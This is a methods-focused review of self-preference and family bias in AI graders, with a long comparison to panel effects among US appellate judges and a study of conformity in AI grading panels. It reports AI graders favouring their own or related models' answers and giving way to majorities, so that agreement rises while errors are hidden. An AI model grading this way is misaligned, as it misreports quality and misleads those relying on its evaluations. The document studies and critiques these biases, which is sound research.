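*194 prompts × 6 pairs × 2 orders × 4 graders = 9,312 verdicts*

The winner of a comparison gets one point, and a tie gives each answer half a point. Awuni and colleagues averaged the scores from the two orders, so if a grader chose a different winner in each order, both answers got half a point. A grader's "support" for a family is the average score it gave that family's answers over all prompts and opponents.

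### Comparing along a row or down a column

The results form a table with a row for each grader and a column for each candidate family. The obvious test of favouritism looks within a row and compares a grader's support for its own family with its support for the other three.

The Qwen grader's support figure for Qwen was 0.620. Its figures for the other three families averaged 0.460, since each comparison is worth exactly one point and a grader's four support figures must add up to 2. The gap of 0.160 looks like strong favouritism. The Yi grader's figure was 0.497 for Yi and averaged 0.501 for the others, a gap of −0.004, so it looks impartial.

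Comparing scores within one column instead keeps the candidate the same and changes the grader. The other three graders gave Qwen 0.544 on average, so Qwen's own grader gave it 0.076 more. Yi averaged 0.421 from the three graders other than its own, and its own grader also gave it 0.076 more. The Yi grader had looked impartial only because Yi's answers were weak.

Some algebra shows why the two comparisons differ. Each cell in the table has three parts:

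*support = 0.5 + candidate's strength + interaction*

Severity is missing because every grader hands out the same number of points. The strengths of the four candidates add up to zero, and so do the interactions in each row and each column. Let *b* be a family's strength and *g* its interaction with its own grader. The other three cells in the row have strengths that add up to −*b* and interactions that add up to −*g*. The other three cells in the column all have strength *b*, and their interactions add up to −*g*. Therefore:

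*row comparison = (0.5 + b + g) − (0.5 − (b + g)/3) = 4/3 × (b + g)*

*column comparison = (0.5 + b + g) − (0.5 + b − g/3) = 4/3 × g*

The column comparison cancels out the candidate's strength, but the row comparison does not. Qwen and Yi have the same *g*, 0.057, but *b* is 0.063 for Qwen and −0.060 for Yi.

| Family | Support from its own grader | Average support from other graders | Row comparison | Part due to strength | Column comparison |
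|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | 0.160 | 0.084 | 0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | 0.057 | 0.023 | 0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | 0.057 | −0.026 | 0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | −0.004 | −0.080 | 0.076 |

(Rounding explains discrepancies of 0.001.)

The row comparisons had a correlation of 0.95 with the families' overall ability, so ranking graders by bias on that basis would mostly have ranked them by their strength as candidates. The column comparisons had a correlation of −0.24. Both methods give the same average over all four families because the differences in strength cancel, so the row comparison measures the panel's total favouritism correctly but attributes it to the wrong graders.

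"Strength" here means only what the four graders agree on, so it includes any preference they all share.

The column comparison can also mislead, because the extra points a grader gives its relatives have to come from other families. If three graders favour their relatives and the fourth is neutral, the three take points from the fourth grader's family, so the neutral grader will seem to favour its own relatives. If each grader takes its extra points equally from the other three families, the figures in the table imply that the Llama grader gave its relatives about 1.3 extra points per 100, not 3.4, and that the other three graders gave theirs 6 or 7.

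### How solid the result is

On average, a family got 6.7 more points per 100 from its own grader than from the others, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 8.4. When Awuni and colleagues repeated the grading with smaller models from the same families, the advantage was 6.6 points. It was positive in all 72 combinations of prompts, grader sizes and rules for ties that they tried, but ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. Removing the Qwen grader from the main analysis reduced the advantage to 3.7 points. The direction of the effect is therefore much more certain than its size. Such an effect can matter in practice, since 18.5% of outcomes differed between a balanced panel and a panel in which one grader shared a family with one of the candidates.

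Awuni and colleagues also checked the result against human judgments. Two language-technology researchers, who did not know which model had written which answer, agreed with each other on 266 of 400 pairs, of which 248 were usable. In a regression on those 248 pairs, a candidate's log-odds of support were 0.370 higher when the grader was a related model. Adding the human verdict to the regression changed this figure to 0.382. Awuni and colleagues conclude that human-judged quality does not explain the favouritism.

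This check is weaker than it looks, because the design almost guarantees the result. All four graders marked each pair, and the human verdict on a pair is the same for all four, so it cannot be correlated with whether the grader is a relative. Adding the verdict to a linear regression would leave the estimate exactly the same, whatever the humans had said. In a logistic regression like this one, adding a useful predictor tends to raise the estimate slightly. It would be more interesting to use the human labels to test whether the Qwen grader is right when it alone prefers a Qwen answer, but this regression does not do that.

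### Familiar text

Graders may favour their relatives' answers because the text is familiar. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), so researchers can measure how predictable an answer is to a grader. Awuni and colleagues averaged the log probabilities of the tokens in the first 400 characters of each answer. The average was −0.69 for relatives' answers and −1.38 for the others, so a typical token in a relative's answer was about twice as likely.

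They then added a measure of how much more predictable the candidate's answer was than its opponent's. The effect of being a relative fell from 0.299 to 0.116 in log-odds, a drop of 61%.

This does not show that familiarity causes 61% of the favouritism. Two models with similar training may predict the same phrases and also grade by similar standards. Predictable answers would then get more support even if predictability had no effect. Predictable answers may also tend to be better in ways that a grader should reward. In a logistic regression, adding a variable can also change the other estimates for purely mathematical reasons. To measure the causal effect, a researcher would have to make answers more or less predictable without changing their quality.

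### Verdicts that reverse with the order

Having each pair in both orders makes it possible to test whether graders are merely inconsistent or are influenced by the order. Suppose a grader has a settled preference between two answers but makes random mistakes, so that it chooses the one it prefers with probability *p* each time. It names different winners in the two orders if it makes exactly one mistake:

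*P(reversal) = 2p(1 − p)*

This is 18% when *p* is 0.9, 42% when *p* is 0.7, and a maximum of 50% when *p* is 0.5. No single pair can exceed 50%, so a mixture of easy and hard pairs cannot either. Independent mistakes therefore cannot reverse more than half of all verdicts.

In this grid, 55.4% of the verdicts reversed, so the order itself must have influenced the graders. They chose the first answer 77.8% of the time. If a grader ignored the content and chose the first answer with probability *q*, its verdict would reverse whenever it chose the same position twice:

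*P(reversal) = q² + (1 − q)²*

The Gemma grader reversed 78.8% of its verdicts (*q* = 0.88), and Yi reversed 53.4% (*q* = 0.63). Llama (47.3%) and Qwen (42.1%) are below the limit, so random mistakes or a mild preference for one position could explain their reversals.

Averaging the grader's verdicts across both answer orders stops a preference for the first answer from helping any candidate. It also hides some favouritism, because a pair whose verdict flips when the order is swapped counts as a tie, even if the grader leaned towards its relative. When Awuni and colleagues kept only the pairs that got the same verdict in both orders, the lift rose from 0.067 to 0.211.

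Keeping only the stable verdicts does more than remove the effect of order, so 0.211 can't be treated as the true figure. A verdict is more likely to stay the same when the answers are swapped if the grader has a strong preference, so the remaining pairs tend to be those on which favouritism is strongest. The mix of graders also changes. Qwen keeps 58% of its pairs and Gemma only 21%, so Qwen counts almost three times as much as Gemma. If reversed pairs merely diluted the average, we could correct for them by dividing 0.067 by the 44.6% of verdicts that were stable. That gives 0.150, so the rest of the increase to 0.211 probably comes from the changed mix.

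### Recent closed models ranking their own answers

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) built a larger grid that includes closed models, whose developers do not release the weights. Eight models answered 620 medical questions from US doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, including its own, without being told which model had written each one.

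The main measure is a column comparison, which subtracts the rank a model gave its own answer from the average rank the other seven graders gave that answer. All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average.

| Grader | Places gained by its own answers | Extra score for its own answers (scale 0–5) | Competing answers it ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|---|
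| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

Like a row comparison, the last column is flawed because it depends on how good the grader's own answers are. Qwen 3.8 27B ranked most competitors above itself, but still placed its own answers higher than the other graders did. The scores are flawed because they depend on how severe the grader is. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other graders did, but ranked them above almost everything else, so it was probably just severe towards all the answers.

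Using ranks removes differences in severity between graders, but it also limits how much favouritism can show, because no answer can rank above first. The other graders gave Claude Opus 5's answers an average rank of about 2.0, so Opus could have moved them up by at most about one place, and it moved them up by 0.97. Its figure is lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's, but that is not evidence that it is less biased. The other graders also push an answer down when they promote their own, which probably accounts for 0.1 to 0.2 places in every row of the table.

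In a second test, the same models held simulated consultations with patients and ranked one another's conversations. The average gain was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places depending on conversation length.

Other studies of closed graders have had mixed results. *GAUGE* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 scored Claude agents (models that carry out tasks) higher than GPT-5.5 did. The gap between the two graders' scores was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for other agents, on a seven-point scale. With only two graders, we can't tell whether Opus favoured Claude or GPT-5.5 was unusually harsh on it. The difference had little effect on the agents' ranking, on which the two graders largely agreed.

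GPT-5.4 showed no overall favouritism in two other tests. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), which compares graders with a program that checks whether agents used software tools correctly, GPT-5.4 overrated its own accuracy by 0.012. Its errors for four other models ranged from −0.024 to +0.034. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents know when not to act, GPT-5.4 gave GPT-5.5 a score of 52.6%, between the 51.2% and 55.2% given by two unrelated graders. Grading tasks like these may depend less on taste than grading an open-ended medical answer does.

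### When the grader's own answer is better

A column comparison shows that a grader disagrees with the other graders, but not that it is wrong. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) therefore defines self-preference as a model rating its own text higher than other text that people consider equally good. It also reports that models better at recognising their own text favour it more.

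Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, included human scores in a regression:

*grader's score = leniency + slope × human score + self-preference + family preference + criterion effect + noise*

Nine models answered 596 prompts and graded the answers, and three trained people scored each answer on the same criteria. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the human scores justified. The GPT and Claude graders also favoured other models from their own families, but the Llama and Mistral graders did not. Llama 3 8B graded its own answers more harshly, mainly on whether they were faithful to the source. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale with a maximum of 1, but about as large as the gap between some of the best models.

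In this regression, an ordinary difference in preferences between a grader and people can look like self-preference. A grader that scores long answers higher than people do, and also writes long answers, will overrate its own answers, just as it would overrate anyone else's long answers. Controlling for length barely changed the results, but other preferences could have the same effect.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026) reduces this problem by combining both kinds of comparison. It measures how much more a grader supports a related candidate than people do, then subtracts the same figure for six control graders, which cancels out any preference that all the graders share. After this subtraction, Claude Sonnet 4 still favoured Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 7.6 points and Claude 3 Opus by 6.3.

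### Tasks with checkable answers

Human scores are unnecessary when a task has a known right answer. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used maths problems, multiple-choice questions and programming tasks. Eleven open-weight models compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The researchers then looked at pairs in which exactly one answer was right.

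Most self-preference by strong models was justified. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer to a maths problem, it was right 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can hold because the model was rarely wrong. If its answer is the right one in 96 of 100 pairs, it can choose its own wrong answer in 86% of the other four and still be right more than 96% of the time when it chooses its own answer.

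The 86% does not prove that the model favours its own work, because a model that has failed to solve a problem may be unable to recognise a correct solution, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tests this by replacing the grader's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the grader is just as likely to choose the substitute, authorship does not affect its choice.

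They repeated the experiments of Chen and colleagues and three other groups. On average, the substitutes accounted for 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and only about half of the results remained statistically significant. Most models showed almost no remaining self-preference on the maths problems, but seven of eleven still favoured their own wrong answers on the multiple-choice questions. Larger Qwen models showed some of the clearest remaining effects, although the maths result for Qwen2.5-72B rests on only 20 wrong answers. Chen and colleagues had found that reasoning before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference, but with the substitutes as a control, it helped only some models.

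A grader can give its own model an advantage even if authorship makes no difference to its marks. A model often can't recognise a right answer to a question it gets wrong. As a grader, it will therefore miss many of its own mistakes, but catch other models' mistakes on questions it can answer. The substitutes show that the cause is often this failure to recognise right answers and not a preference for its own text, but the model may still have an advantage.

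### Grading against a checklist

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether precise criteria prevent self-preference. Their graders decided whether an answer met each item on a checklist. In two of the tests, a computer program could check the items, such as whether a text contained commas or whether code passed a particular test. The researchers considered only items that an answer had failed:

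*ratio = share of its own failures that the grader passed / share of unrelated models' failures that it passed*

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On the programming test, the ratio was 20.15 for GPT-5, 1.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.83 for Qwen3 235B. GPT-5 was also among the best at programming and was the most accurate grader, with 97% of its verdicts correct. Its ratio therefore compares two kinds of rare mistake and can be large even when few verdicts are wrong.

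Like a row comparison, this ratio compares how one grader treats different candidates, so GPT-5's ratio may be high because its failures are harder to spot than other models' failures. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the answers by how often all twelve graders misjudged them. GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 within the two hardest groups. It was 7 in the next group and zero in the easiest. Difficulty explains part of GPT-5's ratio but not most of it. A blind spot particular to GPT-5 could still contribute, because it would not make the answers hard for the other graders.

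The third test used medical conversations and items that required judgment, with the majority vote of five graders as the standard. After the researchers removed each grader's general leniency, GPT-5 still favoured its own answers by 4.6 points out of 100, and Gemma 3 4B by 10.9. The two Llama graders passed their own failing answers less often than those of unrelated models. On a test of following instructions, graders favoured their own answers considerably more when they compared two answers directly than when they used a checklist.

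### Where the findings agree and conflict

These studies agree that how often a grader chooses itself is a poor measure of bias, and that some favouritism usually remains after a correction for quality, though it varies greatly between models and tasks. GPT models show it in most of the studies, but not in the two tests of agents. The evidence for Llama is weak or negative, which fits the small lift in Awuni and colleagues' grid. The direction varies for Qwen. In a column comparison in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Qwen grader gave its own family 2.78 percentage points less support than the other graders did, while Gemma and Llama graders gave theirs 3.80 and 2.63 points more.

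The findings conflict most sharply on Claude. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 20 models compare their own answers with others that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored as equally good. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured the others, and three showed almost no difference. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest preference against its own answers, choosing them in both presentation orders 19% of the time, compared with a baseline of 42%.

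The baseline comes from pairs written by two other models, and measures how often the grader chooses a designated answer in both orders. Subtracting it does not remove the grader's general preferences, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. Each pair counts twice, once with each answer as the designated one, so the baseline should equal half the share of pairs in which the grader chooses the same answer in both orders, whatever its preferences. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may therefore be penalising a feature common in its own answers that it would penalise just as much in another model's. A column comparison would show whether the other graders penalised the same answers.

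No study of recent closed models has combined the strongest methods. Ansari and colleagues' grid has no outside standard, because doctors have not finished reviewing the answers. They report that graders rank their own family's answers 1.27 places higher than other families' graders do, but this figure includes each grader's own answers, so it doesn't show how graders rank answers from other models in their family. Pombal and colleagues tested GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 against known right answers, but did not replace the graders' own failures with equally wrong substitutes. Roytburg and colleagues made that replacement, but the only closed graders in their main results are GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both were less likely to choose their own inferior summaries than other models' inferior ones.

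A better test would have recent closed models grade their own and one another's answers to questions with known answers. For each wrong answer, researchers could compare how often the model that wrote it, related models and unrelated models accept it. Because all the graders would be marking the same wrong answer, its difficulty would cancel out, and researchers could measure a model's favouritism towards its own answers separately from its favouritism towards those of related models.

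## How colleagues change a judge's vote

In the grids described so far, graders never see one another's verdicts. Appeal court judges hear their colleagues' views before they vote, so a judge's vote may depend partly on who else is on the panel.

The US Courts of Appeals, the federal courts just below the Supreme Court, normally decide cases by majority vote in panels of three judges. Each regional court, called a circuit, assigns its own judges to panels nearly at random, although Chilton and Levy found evidence of non-random panels in several circuits. A male judge may therefore sit with two men in one case and with a man and a woman in the next. If the cases are comparable, any difference in how men vote on the two kinds of panel comes from their colleagues. Political scientists call this a **panel effect**, a change in one member's vote caused by who else sits on the panel.

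A panel's decisions can also change without any panel effect. Suppose men side with the plaintiff in 40% of cases and women in 60%, and each judge votes independently. A panel of three men will find for the plaintiff 35% of the time. If a woman replaces one of them, the figure rises to 45%, even though the other two men vote as they did before. This is a **composition effect**. To exclude it, researchers compare only the men's votes, on panels with and without a woman.

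### Women on the panel in sex discrimination cases

In *Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging*, Boyd, Epstein and Martin (2010) examined whether male and female judges vote differently in 13 areas of law, and whether men vote differently when a woman sits on the panel with them. They used matching, which compares each vote with others that are similar on features that predict votes, such as the judge's ideology.

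They found consistent differences between male and female judges only in sex discrimination cases. Men were about 10 percentage points less likely than comparable women to side with the person alleging discrimination. Men were also more likely to side with that person when a woman was on the panel than when the panel was all male. *Racial Diversity and Judicial Influence on Appellate Courts* (Kastellec, 2013) reports this difference as about 13 points. It is easier to interpret as causal than the 10-point difference, because it compares men with men and their colleagues are assigned largely by chance.

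However, chance decides which judges sit together only within one circuit at one time. Suppose men in a liberal circuit side with plaintiffs 50% of the time and men in a conservative circuit 30%, regardless of who sits with them. Women sit on 60% of panels in the liberal circuit and 20% in the conservative one. If we pool equal numbers of panels from each, men who sit with a woman side with plaintiffs 45% of the time and men on all-male panels 37%. This 8-point gap comes entirely from the difference between the circuits, though it looks like an effect of sitting with a woman.

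Erikson (2022), in *Appellate court assignments as a natural experiment*, removed this problem from Boyd and colleagues' data by comparing men who sat with a woman to men on all-male panels only when both were from the same circuit and period. He found an effect of similar size.

### Black judges in affirmative action and death penalty cases

Kastellec's 2013 study covers 182 published decisions, from 1971 to 2008, on whether race-based affirmative action programmes were constitutional. Black judges voted to uphold the programme 94% of the time. Other judges did so 53% of the time on panels without a Black member and 81% of the time on panels with one. After matching on features such as ideology, circuit and year, Kastellec estimated the effect of a Black colleague at 25 to 30 percentage points.

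Panels with at least one Black judge upheld the programme in 27 of 30 cases (90%), compared with about 53% of cases for other panels. A composition effect could account for only part of this gap, because changing one vote changes the result only if the other two judges are split. Since 18% of the cases had a dissent, a randomly chosen judge had split colleagues in about 12% of cases. Replacing that judge could therefore have changed at most about 12% of decisions if the colleagues' votes had stayed the same.

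The estimate is based on only 58 votes by judges sitting with a Black colleague. Nearly all the Black judges were Democratic appointees, so the study mainly compares sitting with a Black Democratic appointee to sitting with a Democratic appointee who is not Black.

*Race, Context, and Judging on the Courts of Appeals* (Kastellec, 2020) reports that adding a Black judge to a panel raised the chance that the panel would grant relief to a prisoner on death row by 23 percentage points, but only if the prisoner was Black. Adding a Democratic appointee who was not Black had no such effect.

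### A recent link between party and votes

Judges' votes have not always depended on their colleagues' party. *Panel Composition and Voting on the U.S. Courts of Appeals over Time* (Kastellec, 2011) uses a random sample of about 11,500 published decisions from 1961 to 2002. Until the mid-1980s, panels of three Democratic appointees and panels of three Republican appointees reached liberal decisions at similar rates. By 2000–2002, the rate was 52% for all-Democratic panels and 29% for all-Republican panels. In those last years, replacing one Democrat on an all-Democratic panel with a Republican lowered the rate by 17 points, but replacing one Republican on an all-Republican panel with a Democrat made no clear difference.

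*Appealing to Large-Language-Model-as-Judge* (Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec, 2026) extended the analysis to about 440,000 published opinions from 1892 to 2025. A language model classified each decision as liberal or conservative, agreeing with human coders about 80% of the time. The large sample let the researchers compare how each judge voted when sitting with different colleagues, while accounting for the circuit and year.

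Judges voted in their party's usual direction 56.6% of the time when all three panel members came from the same party. The rate was 2.3 percentage points lower for the two majority members of a mixed panel and 4.8 points lower for the lone member from the other party. Before 1960, these rates were essentially the same.

When a decision goes against their party's usual direction, lone members dissent about 5% of the time, compared with 2% for judges on single-party panels. Sapiro-Gheiler and Kastellec attribute the panel effect to such cases, but extra dissents make a judge's votes follow party more closely. The 4.8-point fall must therefore come from the panel's decisions. A panel with a lone member decides against that member's party more often, and the lone member nearly always joins the decision.

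### Why colleagues might matter

Researchers have proposed several explanations for panel effects:

- **Persuasion.** A colleague offers facts or arguments that the others would not have considered.
- **Deference to experience.** The others give extra weight to a colleague's conclusion because they think she knows more about the subject, even if her arguments don't convince them.
- **Reluctance to dissent.** A judge who expects to lose goes along with the majority, because writing a dissent takes work and may strain relations.
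- **Threat of exposure.** A lone judge can threaten to write a dissent that would alert a higher court to the majority's departure from precedent.

Panel effects linked to sex or race appear only in certain kinds of cases. A woman on the panel affects men's votes in sex discrimination cases but not in disability cases. Persuasion and deference could each explain this pattern, since a colleague's experience is more relevant to some subjects than to others. Reluctance to dissent could also explain it, because judges have no disagreement to suppress in cases where men and women would have voted alike anyway.

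A more useful test compares colleagues who cast the same vote. Erikson found that when a colleague sided with a female plaintiff, men were more likely to follow if the colleague was a woman. Being outvoted cannot explain that difference, but persuasion or deference could. Kastellec's affirmative action data allow a similar test among Republican appointees who were not Black:

| The judge's two colleagues | Votes to uphold the programme |
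|---|---|
| Two Republicans | 36% |
| One Republican and one Democrat, neither Black | about the same |
| Two Democrats, neither Black | 67% |
| One Black Democrat and one other Democrat | 80% |
| One Black Democrat and one Republican | 86% |

In the last row, Republicans outnumber Democrats on the panel, so the judge has no obvious need to give way. Kastellec concludes that the Black judges' votes alone probably do not explain their influence. The numbers are small, though, and the difference between having one Black colleague and having two other Democrats falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

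Some evidence supports the threat of exposure as an explanation in cases where judges divide by party. In separate work, Kastellec found that a lone judge from the other party had the largest effect only when both the full circuit and the Supreme Court leaned towards that judge and away from the panel's majority. A threat to dissent should work best under those conditions, whereas a good argument should work whatever the higher courts think.

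Judges may also react to a colleague before anyone speaks. In a mock trial by the psychologist Samuel Sommers, jurors who were not Black were less likely to consider a Black defendant guilty if their jury included Black members. They recorded this opinion after seeing who was on the jury but before discussing the case.

Researchers can't tell from court records whether a judge was persuaded by a colleague or deferred to them. They don't hear the deliberations, and two judges who vote alike may have reached the same conclusion independently. Separating persuasion from deference would require showing judges a colleague's conclusion without the reasons.

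### What each judge would have done alone

A vote cast after deliberation reflects both the judge's own view and their response to colleagues. This distorts comparisons between judges, as the earlier example shows. In that example, men would side with the plaintiff in 40% of cases and women in 60%, and their private views are independent. The judges don't persuade each other, but a judge who is alone in the minority sometimes votes with the majority.

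| Recorded votes for the plaintiff | Never gives way | Gives way half the time | Always gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman beside two men | 60% | 52% | 45% |
| Man beside a woman and a man | 40% | 42% | 45% |
| Man beside two men | 40% | 38% | 35% |
| **Gap between the woman and the men on her panel** | **20 points** | **10 points** | **0 points** |
| **Panel effect on the men** | **0 points** | **5 points** | **10 points** |

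(Percentages are rounded.)

Reluctance to dissent can produce a panel effect without changing anyone's mind. It also hides individual differences, because if the minority always gives way, every decision is unanimous and the members of a panel have identical voting records.

Reluctance to dissent could by itself explain the 13-point panel effect in Boyd and colleagues' results only if the private views of men and women differed by at least 26 points. The woman's view decides the majority only when the two men split, and two men with independent views and the same leaning would split at most half the time. The recorded difference is only about 10 points, but judges giving way to their colleagues would have reduced it. The data therefore fit either a modest private difference combined with persuasion or a large one hidden by reluctance to dissent.

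Ideal points estimated from panel votes have the same weakness. Judges who suppress their disagreements will seem to agree with their colleagues more than they do. A judge with moderate views may also look extreme after years of sitting on panels with extreme colleagues.

### Recording a grader's verdict before and after

With AI graders, a researcher can observe the private vote that is missing for judges. The researcher can have each grader mark an answer alone, then assign it co-panellists at random, show it their verdicts and ask for its verdict again. The first verdict measures the grader's own severity or favouritism, and comparing it with the second shows how colleagues change the grader's vote.

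Random assignment matters because a colleague's verdict is also evidence about the answer, and two graders may both pass an answer because it is good. If chance decides whether a grader sees a severe or a lenient colleague's verdict, we can compare the verdicts it then gives on the same answers. If it passes 50% of them after seeing the severe colleague's verdicts and 60% after seeing the lenient colleague's, the panel effect is 10 percentage points.

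The experiment also needs a control in which the grader decides a second time without seeing any colleagues' verdicts. *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026) shows how much this control matters. Seven graders from different companies decided whether 600 computer programs were correct, and Shu used a set of tests to establish the right answers. Each grader first gave its verdicts alone, then decided again after seeing the other six graders' verdicts and short extracts from their reasons. Shu repeated the second step, changing what information the graders saw. The table covers the 280 programs with usable verdicts in every version.

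| What the graders saw before deciding | Programs with a unanimous verdict |
|---|---|
| Nothing (original verdicts) | 43.2% |
| A request to look again, with no colleagues' verdicts | 83.6% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% |
| Colleagues' real verdicts without reasons | 89.6% |
| Colleagues' real verdicts with reasons | 93.9% |

Unanimity rose by about 51 points in the full version, but by 40 points when the graders only looked again. Most of the rise therefore came from the second look rather than the panel. Seeing the real verdicts added 6 points, and seeing the reasons added another 4 (95% interval 0.7 to 8.1). Those 4 points could come from persuasion or from the longer prompt. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that graders that vote separately also share many errors, so agreement alone is poor evidence that they influenced one another.

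The direction of the changes calls for the same caution. When graders saw their colleagues' real verdicts and changed their own, 96% of the changes were towards the majority shown. Conformity may not explain all of these, because unanimity also rose sharply when graders saw no colleagues' verdicts, so many changes there must also have been towards the majority.

Discussion raised agreement among the graders much more than it raised their accuracy. On the 291 programs that Shu could follow through three rounds of discussion, the majority was right 91.8% of the time before discussion and 92.4% afterwards. Before discussion, the majority was wrong on 24 programs, and at least one grader disagreed on 16 of them. Afterwards it was wrong on 22, and the graders were unanimous on all of them, so disagreement was no longer a warning sign of error.

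These results mostly describe programs that were easy to grade. Shu had to drop a program whenever any grader's reply was unusable, which removed 277 of the 600 in the first round of discussion. The panel had originally split four to three on 31% of the dropped programs, compared with 4% of those that remained.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether graders give way when outnumbered. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides of 100 questions about science and technology, and panels of graders decided which side was right. The researchers instructed some graders to start from a true belief about the general topic and others from a false one. Each grader gave a verdict after reading the debate, exchanged arguments with the other graders, and then gave a second verdict.

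In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, graders in the minority changed their verdict 25.1% of the time and graders in the majority 8.2%. Some of this gap might have appeared without any discussion, because a lone verdict is more likely to be a mistake that the grader would correct on a second look. When the researchers required the panel to reach a consensus, the rate for minority graders roughly doubled to 53.8%, while the rate for majority graders fell to 5.1%. Reluctance to dissent might similarly lead judges in the minority to change their votes. The panels' accuracy fell from 49% to 44% during these discussions.

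In seven-member panels of Claude Sonnet 4, graders in the minority were more likely to abandon a right answer (16.5% of the time) than to correct a wrong one (8.6%). The reverse was true in seven-member panels that mixed five models, where minority graders abandoned right answers 11.1% of the time and corrected wrong ones 27.8% of the time. Discussion raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58% to 64%. The mixed panels' instructions also gave each grader a different persona, so the variety of models may not be the only reason for the improvement.

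Graders may also react differently to other models' opinions. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had six graders rate the same answers with and without seeing what other respondents had said about the question. Seeing these responses raised some graders' ratings and lowered those of others. The respondents were not fellow graders, so this was not strictly a panel effect. Still, it suggests that researchers should estimate the effect for each grader separately, because opposite reactions could cancel out in an average.

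The complete design, with randomly assigned colleagues and a second look without them, is still a proposal. Shu included the second look but showed every grader the same panel's verdicts. Carro et al. drew the members of their mixed panels at random from the five models and released their data. A researcher could use that data to test whether a given model changes its verdict more often with some colleagues than with others.

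## What a panel of graders adds and what it hides

Most systems that use several graders collect their verdicts separately, then count or average them. The result therefore depends on which graders are included (a composition effect), but the graders don't influence one another's verdicts (a panel effect).

### From one large grader to several small ones

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed replacing a single large grader, usually GPT-4 at the time, with several smaller ones. The panel had three models from different developers: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. Each model graded the answers independently, and the final grade came from a vote or an average. Verga and colleagues hoped that models from different families would have different biases. Running all three cost seven to eight times less than running GPT-4.

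In one test, the graders decided whether answers to factual questions matched a reference answer. The table shows how well they agreed with people on three question sets, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Grader | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.726 | 0.859 | 0.833 |
| Command R | 0.734 | 0.902 | 0.815 |
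| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.749 | 0.894 | 0.873 |
| Panel of the three small graders | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets, but most of the gain came from dropping GPT-4 and little from pooling. On Natural Questions, the worst of the small graders beat GPT-4 by 0.10, while the panel beat its best member by only 0.014. On HotpotQA, Haiku alone did better than the panel. GPT-4's weaker results were also partly due to its prompt, since telling it not to "overthink" raised its agreement on Natural Questions to 0.725.

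Pooling helped more when the task was to rank chatbots. The panel's ranking correlated at 0.78 with human users' ranking, compared with 0.73 for its best member's and 0.67 for GPT-4's.

### The effective number of votes

A panel's votes are worth less if its members make the same mistakes. To measure this, score each verdict 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose that every grader's error scores have the same variance, σ², and that every pair of graders has the same correlation between their errors, ρ (rho). With *k* graders, the variance of the sum contains *k* variances and *k*(*k* − 1) covariances:

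*variance of the sum = kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²*

Dividing by *k*² gives the variance of the average:

*variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k*

The average of *m* independent graders would have a variance of σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the number of independent graders that would be equally informative:

*effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)*

With nine graders and a ρ of 0.375, the denominator is 4 and the panel is worth 2.25 votes. Doubling it to eighteen graders raises that only to 2.44. Adding more such graders never raises the number above 1/ρ, or 2.67.

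The correlation in the formula should be between the graders' errors, not between their scores. Two perfect graders would always give the same scores, so the formula would count them as one vote if it used the correlation between scores. *RoPoLL* (2026) puts correlations between the scores of 13 graders (0.49 to 0.71) into the formula and finds a ceiling of 1.4 to 2.0 votes. Some of that correlation must come from real differences in the quality of the answers, so the ceiling is probably too low.

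The effective number also doesn't determine how often the majority is right. Take three graders, each wrong on 6 of 30 answers:

| How the errors fall | ρ | Effective votes | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three graders miss the same 6 answers | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| Each pair of graders misses 3 answers together | 0.375 | 1.7 | 30% |
| Independently | 0 | 3 | about 10% |

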